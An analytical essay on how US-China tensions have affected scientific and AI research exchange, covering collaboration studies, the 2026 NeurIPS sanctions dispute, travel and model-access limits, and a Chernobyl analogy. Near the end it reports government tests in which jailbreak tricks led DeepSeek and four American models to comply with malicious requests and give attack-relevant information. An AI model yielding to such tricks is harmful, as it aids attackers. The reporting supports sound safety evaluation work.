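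Jia and colleagues' results on ethnicity are hard to reconcile with those of Flynn and colleagues. Among scientists with Chinese partners, Asian and non-Asian scientists lost citations at nearly the same rate overall, although Asian scientists lost more on NIH-funded work. Among scientists without Chinese partners, those with Asian surnames gained about 9% in citations relative to the rest. This suggests that the harm depended on ties to China, whereas Flynn and colleagues found that ties made no difference. Both may be right, because "Asian" includes Indian and Japanese scientists, citations are not the same as papers, and Jia and colleagues measured change from a baseline of 2015 to 2018, when some ethnically Chinese researchers may already have been publishing less. Still, citing the two studies together as proof that ethnic hostility drove scientists away overlooks their disagreement.

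Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists. Two had lost their NIH money for several years because of an investigation, and one of them had nearly closed their laboratory. Others had kept their funding but felt they had to choose between federal grants and Chinese partners, because any mistake on a form could bring an inquiry. They spent time asking university administrators about rules that kept changing. Several had given up new projects with China and moved to other subjects. Scientists of Chinese heritage felt the pressure more than the rest. These accounts describe a chilling effect, but one set off by enforcement, which was a current threat to people's funding.

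Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, examined the change of topic more closely. They matched 6,926 scientists in the United States who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists with other foreign partners. They tracked changes of topic by comparing the journals each scientist cited in new and older papers. From 2019, those with Chinese partners received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the others and moved further from their old topics. By the end of 2021, 92% of them were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others. The departures were concentrated in fields where the two countries compete, including engineering and computing.

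Scientists who changed topic lost less funding on average, but changing topic did little or nothing to protect people of Asian descent or those early in their careers. In the most sensitive fields, those who moved lost even more. The funding figures can't show whether scientists applied less often or reviewers rejected them more often. Li and colleagues also didn't randomly assign scientists to change topic, so those who moved and kept their grants may have been better placed to begin with. Still, when researchers leave a sensitive subject, any exchanges they might have had with foreigners about it are lost, and a count of joint papers wouldn't show why.

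*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (2023), by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, found that Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans also published work of lower average quality and had less accomplished co-authors after the China Initiative began. These researchers worked less with Americans and shifted toward more basic research. The effects were worst for the most productive researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated. Flynn and colleagues found no clear loss among researchers in China, but they studied people who had relied on American papers, which remain available after a relationship ends. Aghion and colleagues studied people who had relied on American colleagues, and losing a colleague also means losing access to their unwritten know-how.

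### What Chinese-origin scientists say they fear

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, in the last months of the China Initiative. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65% worried about collaborating with China and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. Engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to feel this way.

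Among those who felt unsafe, 67% cited government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65% cited anti-Asian hate and violence, so fear of government action and fear of public hostility were about equally common. Only 38% cited American officials' verbal attacks on the Chinese government or its policies. Of the 445 who planned to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, and 66% feared that Chinese collaborations would bring them under suspicion. The fear about forms is easier to address, because a funding agency can write clearer forms and promise not to treat honest errors as crimes.

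These percentages are probably too high. Xie and colleagues ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group that scientists founded after Chen's arrest, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer. The researchers warn that both main sources of bias would exaggerate the harm. Thinking about leaving also doesn't mean that a scientist will leave. The researchers analysed more than 2.3 million papers and found that the number of scientists of Chinese origin returning to China was already growing steadily before 2018. By that year, three to five times as many were returning annually as in 2005 to 2010, depending on field and seniority. Return migration then sped up in most fields, so the initiative added to a trend that Chinese salaries and research budgets had started. The total remained very small compared with the number who stayed.

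### An older break in exchange

The First World War interrupted science far more severely. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies what happened when the Allied countries and the Central Powers stopped exchanging research in 1914 and Allied scientists continued to boycott German and Austrian colleagues after the war. Scientists cited recent work from the other side less often. Those who had depended on the best foreign research then published fewer papers in leading journals, produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The losses were about twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

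The comparison shows how much damage a complete break can do. But war also cut off the post and took scientists away from their laboratories, and the boycott formally excluded scientists from conferences and associations, so this case can't isolate the effect of hostile feeling either. Flynn and colleagues borrowed their measures of citation from this study, yet found no comparable loss of output in China after 2016. This may be because Chinese scientists can still download American papers within minutes, or because four years is too short for the damage to appear.

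### How far to trust the results

Guessing ethnicity from names is probably a minor flaw. Software will mistake some people for Chinese and miss others, but these errors blur the two groups together, which tends to make a real difference look smaller than it is. A bigger concern with the student results is that students who post a CV on ORCID publish more than students who don't. The findings therefore describe active researchers better than students in general.

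China's scientific rise is harder to rule out as an explanation, because Chinese researchers would have cited more Chinese work in any case. Flynn and colleagues try to account for this trend by using references to British papers as a benchmark. But they compare changes in percentage points, and their figures imply that Chinese teams drew about 21% of their references from American papers and only 4% from British ones. Suppose these teams had replaced 8% of both with Chinese papers, simply because they had grown more confident in their own country's science. The American share would have dropped by 1.7 points and the British share by 0.3. The gap of 1.4 points matches the effect that Flynn and colleagues attribute to tensions. The two shares had moved in parallel before 2016, even though Chinese science was already growing fast, so something did change that year, but it need not have been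 aimed at the United States.

Chinese policy may also have reduced scientific exchange. Flynn and colleagues treat the tensions as mainly American in origin, because China's measures were more gradual and rarely targeted the United States by name. But China had been recruiting scientists back from abroad since well before 2016, and it began a program for younger researchers in 2013. According to Mazzocco and Mei, its Thousand Talents Program damaged trust because some recruits secretly drew salaries or grants in both countries. American officials cannot stop scientists in China from citing American papers, so if those scientists cite fewer of them, pressure within China or a preference for national science is at least as likely a cause as hostility from the US government.

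The studies also combine speeches, prosecutions, visa rules, tariffs and public opinion into a single "treatment". Together, they provide strong evidence that this combination reduced the movement of people and damaged careers. There is fairly good evidence that fear spread beyond the people the law was likely to affect. The evidence that hostility would have had this effect without investigations is thin and comes mostly from the comparison between states.

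None of the studies reports a separate result for AI safety. The findings on computing suggest AI researchers were at least as exposed as others. However, many safety researchers work for companies and need no federal grants, so the most common fear Xie and colleagues found among people avoiding such grants would affect them less. They instead face employers' secrecy rules that most university scientists do not.

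### A study that could separate attitudes from law

If formal enforcement caused most of the harm, ethnically Chinese scientists should have begun to recover relative to their colleagues after the China Initiative ended in February 2022, but not if general hostility caused it. Flynn and colleagues' data stop in 2019, but the same databases now cover the later years and could be used to test this. The test would be imperfect because the government kept investigating under other names.

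An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers in Beijing and London could send AI safety researchers in the United States the same short request, such as for a blank incident-report form or advice on running a published test. The organisers would randomly choose which recipients heard from each city. Half of each group would also receive a lawyer's letter confirming that they could legally answer and that no one needed to report it. If recipients helped the London researchers more than the Beijing ones, and the letter closed the gap, fear of the law would be the cause. If the gap remained despite the letter, even for a blank form that could hardly help a rival build anything, attitudes would be the likelier explanation.

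The organisers would need nearly 400 recipients in each of the four groups to detect a fall in helpful replies from 50% to 40%. AI safety may be too small a field for that, so they might have to include computer security researchers or settle for detecting a fall to 30%, which takes about 90 per group. They should run the same experiment in China, with requests from Boston and Singapore, because none of these studies directly measures how Chinese hostility toward the United States affects scientists in China.

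## How much exchange has AI research lost?

Researchers in the United States and China write far more AI papers together than they did in 2010, but these papers have become a smaller share of what the two countries publish. Whether that is a loss depends on how many joint papers they would have written if relations had stayed good. Other kinds of exchange can change faster, because a conference, consulate or company can exclude people overnight.

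### Joint papers

Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2023 that the number of AI papers with authors at both American and Chinese institutions had roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, though growth had slowed to about 2% by the end of that period. Japanese government analysts found that joint American-Chinese papers in all fields fell by 5% in 2021, while international papers in general rose by 7%. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research data, discusses this finding and says AI was an exception to the fall.

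The findings of Marina Zhang, of the University of Technology Sydney, are less encouraging. She analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that the two countries' partnership in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy. The share of joint publications has since declined. Their number was still rising slowly in 2021, but the share can fall at the same time because both countries also publish more on their own. Her choice of database may also matter, because Web of Science is strongest on journals, whereas AI researchers present much of their best work at conferences.

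In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. They describe international collaboration in machine learning as concentrated. A field that relies on a few partnerships loses more if one of them breaks down.

The largest of these conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), received 21,575 papers in 2025 and accepted 5,290, according to NeurIPS (2025). The magazine WIRED used an AI coding tool to read the accepted papers and found 141 with authors at both American and Chinese institutions. It had found 134 among the 4,497 papers from 2024. The number of joint papers rose, but their share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. At the 2024 share, there would have been about 158 joint papers in 2025, 17 more than WIRED found, but a difference that small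 could easily be chance.

Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that he sees "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. WIRED counted somewhat more than his remark suggests. Perhaps established partnerships continue while new ones have become rare.

*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues) found that AI scientists who move between the two countries often keep working with people in the country they left. A student who moves from Beijing to Pittsburgh may produce joint papers for decades. If fewer students move, the number of joint papers will fall only years later. A professor at an American public university told The Wire China that his department now struggles to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University,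 so the effect on papers may not have appeared yet.

AlShebli and colleagues also compared joint papers with similar papers that each country produced without the other, and found that the joint ones had more impact. This may partly reflect who collaborates, since scientists with strong reputations find foreign partners more easily. Joint authors also have colleagues in two countries who are likely to notice and cite their paper. But even if only part of the advantage comes from working together, losing a joint paper means losing more impact than losing an average paper would.

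### Joint papers compared with chance

Another way to measure the loss is to estimate how many joint papers countries would write if they chose partners at random. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, did this with nearly two million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021. For each year, they built random networks in which every country kept, on average, its real number of partner countries and its real volume of collaboration. They then checked whether each pair of countries worked together more or less than in the random networks.

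The number of joint papers can grow and still fall below what chance would predict. In a simplified example, suppose the world produces 500 papers, each by researchers from two countries, and China and the United States each take part in 100. Those papers have 1,000 country slots, so chance would pair China with the United States on about 100 × 100 / 1,000 = 10 papers. Then suppose China's papers triple to 300, the United States stays at 100, and the world's total grows to 700. Chance would now predict 300 × 100 / 1,400, or about 21 joint papers. If the actual number had risen from 10 to 15, it would have grown by half but would be 30% below that prediction.

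American-Chinese collaboration and citation grew from 2000 to 2021, but fell increasingly short of the level expected from the two countries' output. Gallo and colleagues conclude that both countries are "holding back". Their comparison doesn't account for distance, language or differences in what the two countries study, so it can't show that anyone held back on purpose. The gap also began to open in the 2000s, long before the China Initiative, so hostility since 2016 can't explain all of it.

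| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Index | Joint AI papers, 2010–2021 | Up about fourfold, with slow growth at the end |
| ETO | Joint papers around 2021 | Down in science as a whole, but not in AI |
| Zhang, in The Wire China | AI partnership over 25 years | Peaked in 2019 |
| WIRED | Joint papers at NeurIPS | 134 in 2024 and 141 in 2025 |
| Gallo and colleagues | Joint AI work compared with chance, 2000–2021 | Further and further below expectation |

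Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States in AI research and away from China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the reverse, even though several are close American allies or partners. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. A safety technique from Beijing could therefore reach California through a laboratory in Paris or Tokyo, although know-how that depends on personal contact would be harder to pass on this way.

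### Joint papers on AI safety

None of these studies counts safety papers separately. Researchers at Georgetown estimated in 2024 that safety made up about 2% of AI research between 2017 and 2022, or about 30,000 papers. About 40% of those had American authors and 12% had Chinese authors. Even if every safety paper with a Chinese author also had an American one, there would have been only about 3,600 joint papers in six years. If safety researchers collaborated as often as those at NeurIPS, there would have been about 900, or 150 a year.

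That figure is only a rough guide because it applies one conference's rate to a different set of papers. Safety researchers may collaborate more than others because they often believe the danger is shared, or they may collaborate less because so many of them work for companies. The subject of a joint paper also matters. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, helped write *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024. The paper showed that prominent scientists in both countries worry about the same dangers, but it is mostly about policy, and an engineer would learn more from a joint paper on how to test a model.

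With so few papers, safety research is also vulnerable to small changes. If ten laboratories that each produced three joint papers a year stopped working with foreign partners, the field would lose 30 of the 150 papers, or a fifth. A loss that size would be hard to notice in the figures for AI as a whole.

### The NeurIPS affair, 23–27 March 2026

In a handbook published on 23 March 2026, NeurIPS told that year's authors and reviewers that its Californian foundation had to comply with American sanctions. The foundation therefore could not accept papers from anyone on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, with whom Americans may not do business. The rule also covered anyone whom NeurIPS "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with" a listed party, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. Caixin's *Top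 AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that this was the first time the conference had explicitly tied submissions to sanctions. The foundation counted peer review and publication as "services" that it could not provide to anyone the rule covered.

The handbook also linked to a search tool that covers several other sanctions lists. One of these is a list of companies that the Treasury connects with China's military or surveillance, such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. It bars Americans from trading these companies' shares, but not from reviewing their papers. Anyone who followed the link would have concluded that Huawei's researchers could no longer submit. The Wire China understood the rule to exclude their co-authors too, who could have included people at American universities.

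Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026) reported that on Wednesday 25 March the China Computer Federation, China's main association of computer scientists, asked Chinese researchers to boycott NeurIPS by refusing to review for it or submit papers. The federation also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences. Chinese universities often use that list to judge academics' work, so removal would have made a NeurIPS paper count for less in a researcher's career.

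On Thursday the Chinese Association of Automation joined the boycott. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national federation of scientific societies, accused NeurIPS of introducing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). Outside China, Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, said she would not referee for NeurIPS that year, although she had no connection with a listed institution or a sanctioned country. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* also quotes Anthony Zador, an American neuroscientist, who thought the policy as first written would have been "pointless and self-destructive".

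On Friday 27 March CAST announced that it would stop funding travel to the conference and would give the money to people attending Chinese conferences or foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars. CAST's *Statement* (2026) doesn't forbid anyone to submit a paper, though newspapers described the announcement as a boycott. The statement bars applicants for CAST's own projects from listing a NeurIPS 2026 paper among their representative achievements, but CAST will still recognise a paper's influence if the relevant Chinese scientific society has evaluated it.

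NeurIPS apologised and replaced the link the same day. It attributed the mistake to "miscommunication between the NeurIPS Foundation and our legal team" and said it had never intended to go further than the law required (NeurIPS, 2026). The correction reopened the conference to companies such as Huawei, but organisations on the narrower list still can't submit papers. Tang puts the number of Chinese entities on that list at about 873.

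### Law, error and national feeling

American law restricts dealings with the people and organisations on the narrower list, but it is less clear how far it restricts reviewing their papers. According to WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, the limits on doing business with sanctioned organisations include no rules on academic publishing or conferences. The Transmitter reports that in 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to ask permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, including Iran and Cuba. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born physicist and neuroscientist in London, wanted to know whether the foundation had even asked the Treasury for an exemption. NeurIPS told its critics that its corrected policy matched those of other large computing publishers, so its legal caution is at least widely shared.

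The exclusion of Huawei and similar companies was an error. There is no sign that the organisers disliked Chinese researchers, and their committee includes people at Peking University and at the Chinese company Ant Group. But such errors are more likely when lawyers worry more about breaking sanctions than about shutting out scientists. The IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes many journals, had done something similar in May 2019, when it barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers after new American export restrictions. It lifted the ban within a week. Both organisations excluded Chinese colleagues when the law did not require it, and reversed the decision after protests.

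The first Chinese protests can be explained without nationalism, since scientists in any country would probably object to such a rule, and a few in Singapore and the United States did. The response after the apology is harder to explain without it. The exclusion had ended within four days, yet The Wire China reported in April that CAST still refused to count the conference's papers. A former NeurIPS area chair (a senior reviewer) said many of his peers would not submit for fear of seeming "politically incorrect" in China and harming their careers. CAST also had a practical and nationalist interest in the dispute, since it and other national bodies had asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make them more competitive.

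American law and the foundation's error caused the dispute, and Chinese institutions' pride and ambition prolonged it. A Chinese safety researcher with a paper ready for the May deadline could legally submit it, but might have received less credit for it at home.

### Whether Chinese researchers came back

NeurIPS scheduled its 2026 conference for December, with the main meeting in Sydney and others in Atlanta and Paris. Counting the accepted papers by country and comparing them with 2025 would best show whether Chinese researchers came back. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) recorded the authors' institutions for every paper accepted in 2025 for AI World, a project that maps the AI industry and its research. By their count, Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the top contributor and China had overtaken the United States. KrASIA adds that Peking University and the University of Chinese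 Academy of Sciences came third and fourth.

Until someone repeats the count for 2026, the only evidence is indirect, most of it fairly encouraging. NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) reported that Liu Tieyan, formerly of Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, would be the first invited speaker at NeurIPS from a mainland Chinese university or institute. That shows that the organisers wanted Chinese scientists there and that at least one leading scientist was willing to come, but not how many ordinary authors stayed away. In August NeurIPS (2026) reported 477 workshop proposals, many more than the year before, but it didn't break the figure down by country, and the new sites may have attracted more proposals.

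The International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2026 offers a partial comparison. Mainland Chinese institutions accounted for about 44% of the contribution from the top 50 institutions there, according to the South China Morning Post. However, the figure comes from an analysis that circulated on social media and leaves out smaller institutions, and researchers had submitted the papers months before the dispute.

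The China Computer Federation had downgraded the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, which met in Bremen in August. Chinese researchers still submitted more papers than anyone else, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. If a real downgrade didn't deter them, the threat to NeurIPS may not have deterred many either. The cases differ somewhat, though, because a call for a boycott makes a conference seem more unpatriotic than a downgrade does. Leiphone also reports that visa problems kept Chinese authors away. Since the conference was in Germany, American visa rules probably weren't the main obstacle.

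### Limits on travel

American visa rules restrict who can meet. A proclamation that President Trump signed in May 2020 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. It exempts undergraduates and doesn't bar scientists without such ties. But computer science departments at several leading Chinese universities do some military work, and a student may not know whether a consular officer will treat that work as support for the policy.

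The rules have also changed unpredictably. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, including those of students in critical fields. Three months later Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. A student choosing between Boston and Singapore that summer had good reason to choose Singapore, whatever the government finally did. Other restrictions were not aimed at China. The $100,000 fee that Trump imposed in September 2025 on many new visas for skilled workers also applies to Indian and German engineers. Roudi told The Transmitter he had never attended NeurIPS, partly because Iranians spend so long applying for American visas.

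China restricts travel abroad by some people who work in AI. It has reportedly advised leading researchers not to visit the United States. The Information reported in 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company's owner was holding their passports. In 2026 regulators barred two executives of Manus, an AI company that had moved its team to Singapore, from leaving China, according to The News' *China boycotts global AI conference following restrictions from US-sanctioned research entities*. The regulators were investigating whether Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus had broken rules on investment, technology exports or national security.

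The Manus case concerns a business deal more than research, and passports were apparently held to protect AI capabilities. But the same engineers know how their models fail and what has worked to prevent it, so limiting their travel holds back safety knowledge too.

American and Chinese scientists have also become wary of travel that both governments permit. Ren said that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. The professor at the American public university, whose research is all public, told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". Holding a conference in several countries, as NeurIPS did in 2026, can help with visas but does little for people who fear what their own employer or government will think.

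### Limits on access to models

American companies also restrict who can use their models. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API access from China, where it had never officially offered the service. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by organisations from countries it doesn't serve, including China, wherever those companies operate. A Chinese-owned laboratory in Singapore therefore can't use Claude, even for safety research, unless Anthropic makes an exception.

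This matters for safety because researchers learn a lot by trying to make a model misbehave. Americans can do this freely with the best Chinese models, which are open, but Chinese researchers can't legitimately do it with the best American ones. They can read what others publish about those models, but can't check it or look for failures that appear only in Chinese. American companies can also miss serious flaws, because a tester in Shanghai who finds one in Claude has broken the terms of use and may not want to report it.

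Foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, lost access to Anthropic's strongest models in a June 2026 suspension. Rivalry with China is a poor explanation for excluding allies. A rule based on citizenship can exclude a British safety tester as easily as a Chinese engineer, while an American who works for a careless company keeps access.

### What still crosses the border

American and Chinese researchers exchange far more through open papers and models, which they can use without meeting, than by writing together. WIRED counted 63 papers with American authors at NeurIPS 2025 that used Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, and 106 papers with Chinese authors that used Meta's Llama models. Delip Rao of the University of Pennsylvania told The Wire China that DeepSeek and Qwen had changed how others in the industry work, just as Chinese companies had built on a model design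 from the West.

Peer review can also lead a company to disclose safety knowledge it had left out. *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model in September 2025, after reviewers' comments led the company to add details about its training data and the model's safety. A British journal acted as the intermediary, and the reviewers and DeepSeek did not need to be on friendly terms. If *Nature* had applied a rule like the one in the NeurIPS handbook, as people first understood it, a company on any of the lists could not have had this kind of review.

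Open models are a limited source of safety knowledge. A researcher can download a model and measure how often it helps with dangerous requests, but only someone at the company that developed it can explain what the company tried first or how close the model came to causing harm during training.

### What companies keep from everyone

American companies usually keep such information secret from each other too. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some papers by six months to protect its competitive position. According to the newspaper's sources, the company had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers about security weaknesses. If the sources are right, rivalry between companies kept a safety finding secret. Much of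 the safety knowledge that Chinese researchers lack therefore can't be counted as a loss from hostility between nations, because American competitors lack it too.

However, American companies have begun to share some of this knowledge with each other. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests on each other's models, including checks for deception and willingness to help with misuse. Earlier that year, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large American AI companies, had agreed to exchange information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. When a warning goes to every member but to no Chinese company, secrecy toward competitors no longer explains why Chinese engineers don't receive it, because the members also compete with each other.

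The forum has no European members either, so hostility isn't the only remaining explanation. Its members have similar lawyers, face the same courts and can more easily find out whether a competitor has misused a report. But if they admitted a French company and still refused a Chinese one with similar models and safeguards, commercial secrecy would be a weak excuse.

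## Does development in isolation make technology less safe?

If American companies warn one another about a fault but not Chinese companies, Chinese models are less safe as a result only if the warning contains something their makers didn't know and would have acted on. AI is too new to have much of a record on this, but nuclear power has a long one. The clearest case is the Soviet reactor type that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. The operators there didn't know how much depended on the precaution they neglected, unlike the teams in the race model, who knowingly give up precautions to win.

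### The fault in the Chernobyl reactors

The Soviet Union's RBMK reactors used graphite to slow neutrons, which keeps a chain reaction going, and water to carry away heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons. When it boiled, the steam absorbed fewer, so the reaction sped up and boiled more water. In most Western reactors, the water also slows the neutrons, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away.

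Operators controlled the reaction by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core from above. Most rods had graphite below the absorber to keep water out of the space the rod left when it rose. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorber arrived. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

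This mattered little as long as enough rods were already partly lowered. The rules set a minimum equivalent to 15 rods. Soviet investigators later calculated that with the equivalent of only seven, the emergency shutdown would strengthen the reaction for the first eight seconds.

On 26 April 1986, the operators of Chernobyl's Unit 4 were running a test at 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700, with nearly all the control rods raised. An engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button, and a power surge destroyed the reactor. *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), usually called INSAG-7, states that the rods were probably a decisive factor, but that nobody may ever know for certain.

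### The warnings before 1986

In 1975 a local power surge damaged Unit 1 of the Leningrad plant, an RBMK reactor like those at Chernobyl. INSAG-7 reports that the staff at Chernobyl never learned what had happened at Leningrad or why, because the Soviet organisations that ran the plants didn't exchange such information. INSAG-7 blames poor communication more than deliberate secrecy, but secrecy made the problem worse. The Leningrad plant belonged to the ministry that built the country's nuclear weapons, while Chernobyl belonged to the energy ministry.

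One result of the Leningrad accident did reach Chernobyl. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the fatal test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the authorities had added the 15-rod minimum to the regulations after 1975. He and his colleagues thought it was meant to help them spread power evenly through the core. Dyatlov went to prison for the accident and had a motive to blame the designers, but INSAG-7 agrees with him on this. The operators knew the rule but not the reason for it. Their computer was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate how many rods' worth they had left. If they thought the limit was only there to help them spread power evenly, they had little reason to abandon a test over it.

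The fault in the rods came to light in 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. According to the Soviet commission whose report INSAG-7 reprints, engineers also saw it in that year's start-up tests at Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. This time the chief designer's organisation told every RBMK plant about the fault and said it intended to limit how many rods operators could raise completely. It never imposed the limit, and nobody redesigned the rods. Most of those who knew about the fault seem to have thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

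Information about the Leningrad accident didn't reach the people who needed it. They did receive the results of the Ignalina tests, but nothing changed. INSAG-7 lists "inadequate and ineffective exchange of important safety information" among the causes, along with an unsafe design, weak safety analysis, bad procedures and a regulator that couldn't resist pressure to keep producing electricity.

### Isolation from whom?

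All of that happened inside one country. There is less evidence that isolation from foreigners made Soviet reactors less safe. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American engineers published a great deal about operator training and the need to study small failures. INSAG-7 says the Soviet Union didn't act on these lessons, although they were available.

Foreign experts were more useful after the accident. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the operators and left out the fault in the control rods. The international advisory group found their account plausible and largely repeated it. But when analysts abroad tried to reproduce the power surge from the Soviet figures, some found that steam alone couldn't easily account for it. They suggested the rods as another cause, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. According to INSAG-7,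 a competent independent review of the design would have exposed its faults before the accident. Soviet reviewers could have done that too, with enough independence.

Nationalism can also stop people from learning from information they already have. After Chernobyl, Western nuclear spokesmen had to reassure an anxious public. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they stressed how different their own reactors were and endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error. The differences were real, but they could also serve as an excuse not to look for similar weaknesses at home.

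Three Mile Island shows that a warning can fail to reach the people who need it even without hostility or state secrecy. In 1977, a valve stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio and misled the operators in much the same way as one later did at Three Mile Island. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged his colleagues to warn its customers, but the warning didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island, even though both plants were in the United States.

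### What happened when operators began to share

On 15 May 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall fell, nuclear operators from 31 countries met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) lists their aims as faster exchange of information about reactors, a shared database and direct contact between staff at different plants. Lord Marshall, the head of Britain's electricity generating board, regretted that "we have needed accidents to persuade us", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*.

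WANO's founders chose a structure that suited a divided world. It had offices in Moscow, Atlanta, Paris and Tokyo, so no bloc controlled it. Its members were the organisations that ran reactors. A British minister told Parliament in June 1989 that WANO was independent of government and that his department had sent nobody to the launch (Hansard (1989)). Members report failures and near-failures to WANO, which shares the reports with other members but doesn't publish them. Engineers from other plants also visit members to review how they run their reactors. An operator could therefore admit a mistake to a counterpart in a hostile country without disclosing it to the press or a foreign ministry.

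By its own count, WANO now has more than 125 members, which operate more than 460 reactors. This shows that rivals will share incident reports, but not that sharing them prevented accidents. Nearly every operator joined at the start, so there are no outsiders to compare them with. Soviet engineers also began to improve the RBMK reactors straight after Chernobyl, three years before WANO existed, so WANO can't be credited with those changes. They added absorbers to the core, used more highly enriched fuel and built a shutdown system that worked in 2.5 seconds.

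The accident record is too short to settle the matter. In a speech for WANO's thirtieth anniversary, Mitchell counted three major accidents that had damaged the cores of commercial reactors: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in 2011. The world's reactors had run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years by 1989 and have run for about 15,000 since, so two of the three accidents happened in the first quarter of those reactor-years. If an accident had been equally likely in every reactor-year, there would still have been about a 16% chance of at least two of the three happening in that quarter, so the apparent improvement could be luck.

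Fukushima's owner belonged to WANO. In 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment, which was a fair warning to any operator on a coast. As with the rods, the people responsible did too little about the warning. Sharing probably helps, since operators can't respond to a danger they haven't heard of, but the information has to reach someone with the power to shut down a reactor or pay for a higher wall.

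### How American and Chinese safeguards compare

American and Chinese AI developers are much less isolated than Chernobyl's operators were, because they read each other's papers. If isolation still makes a difference, their safeguards should differ in how well they work. In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

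A result like this from a rival's government calls for caution. The US commerce secretary presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI also marked models down for repeating the Chinese government's narratives, which is a political fault more than a safety one. In a *Nature* paper the same month, DeepSeek, which has the opposite interest, rated R1's safety as moderate, about equal to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with the company's filters running. Both findings may be accurate, because CAISI tested the downloadable version of the model, which lacks the filters DeepSeek runs on its own service. That choice was reasonable, since a criminal can download the model too, but it means the result reflects the effect of open release as well as how DeepSeek trained the model.

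American safeguards also fail. In 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. In less than 12 hours of testing, it got past the safeguards of all four and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The office agreed that it had run too few trials to compare the four, so its results can't rank them against Chinese models either. But as an American agency, it had no national reason to make American models look bad.

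The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, has independent experts grade companies on their safety practices. Its December 2025 grades were:

| Company | Country | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ |
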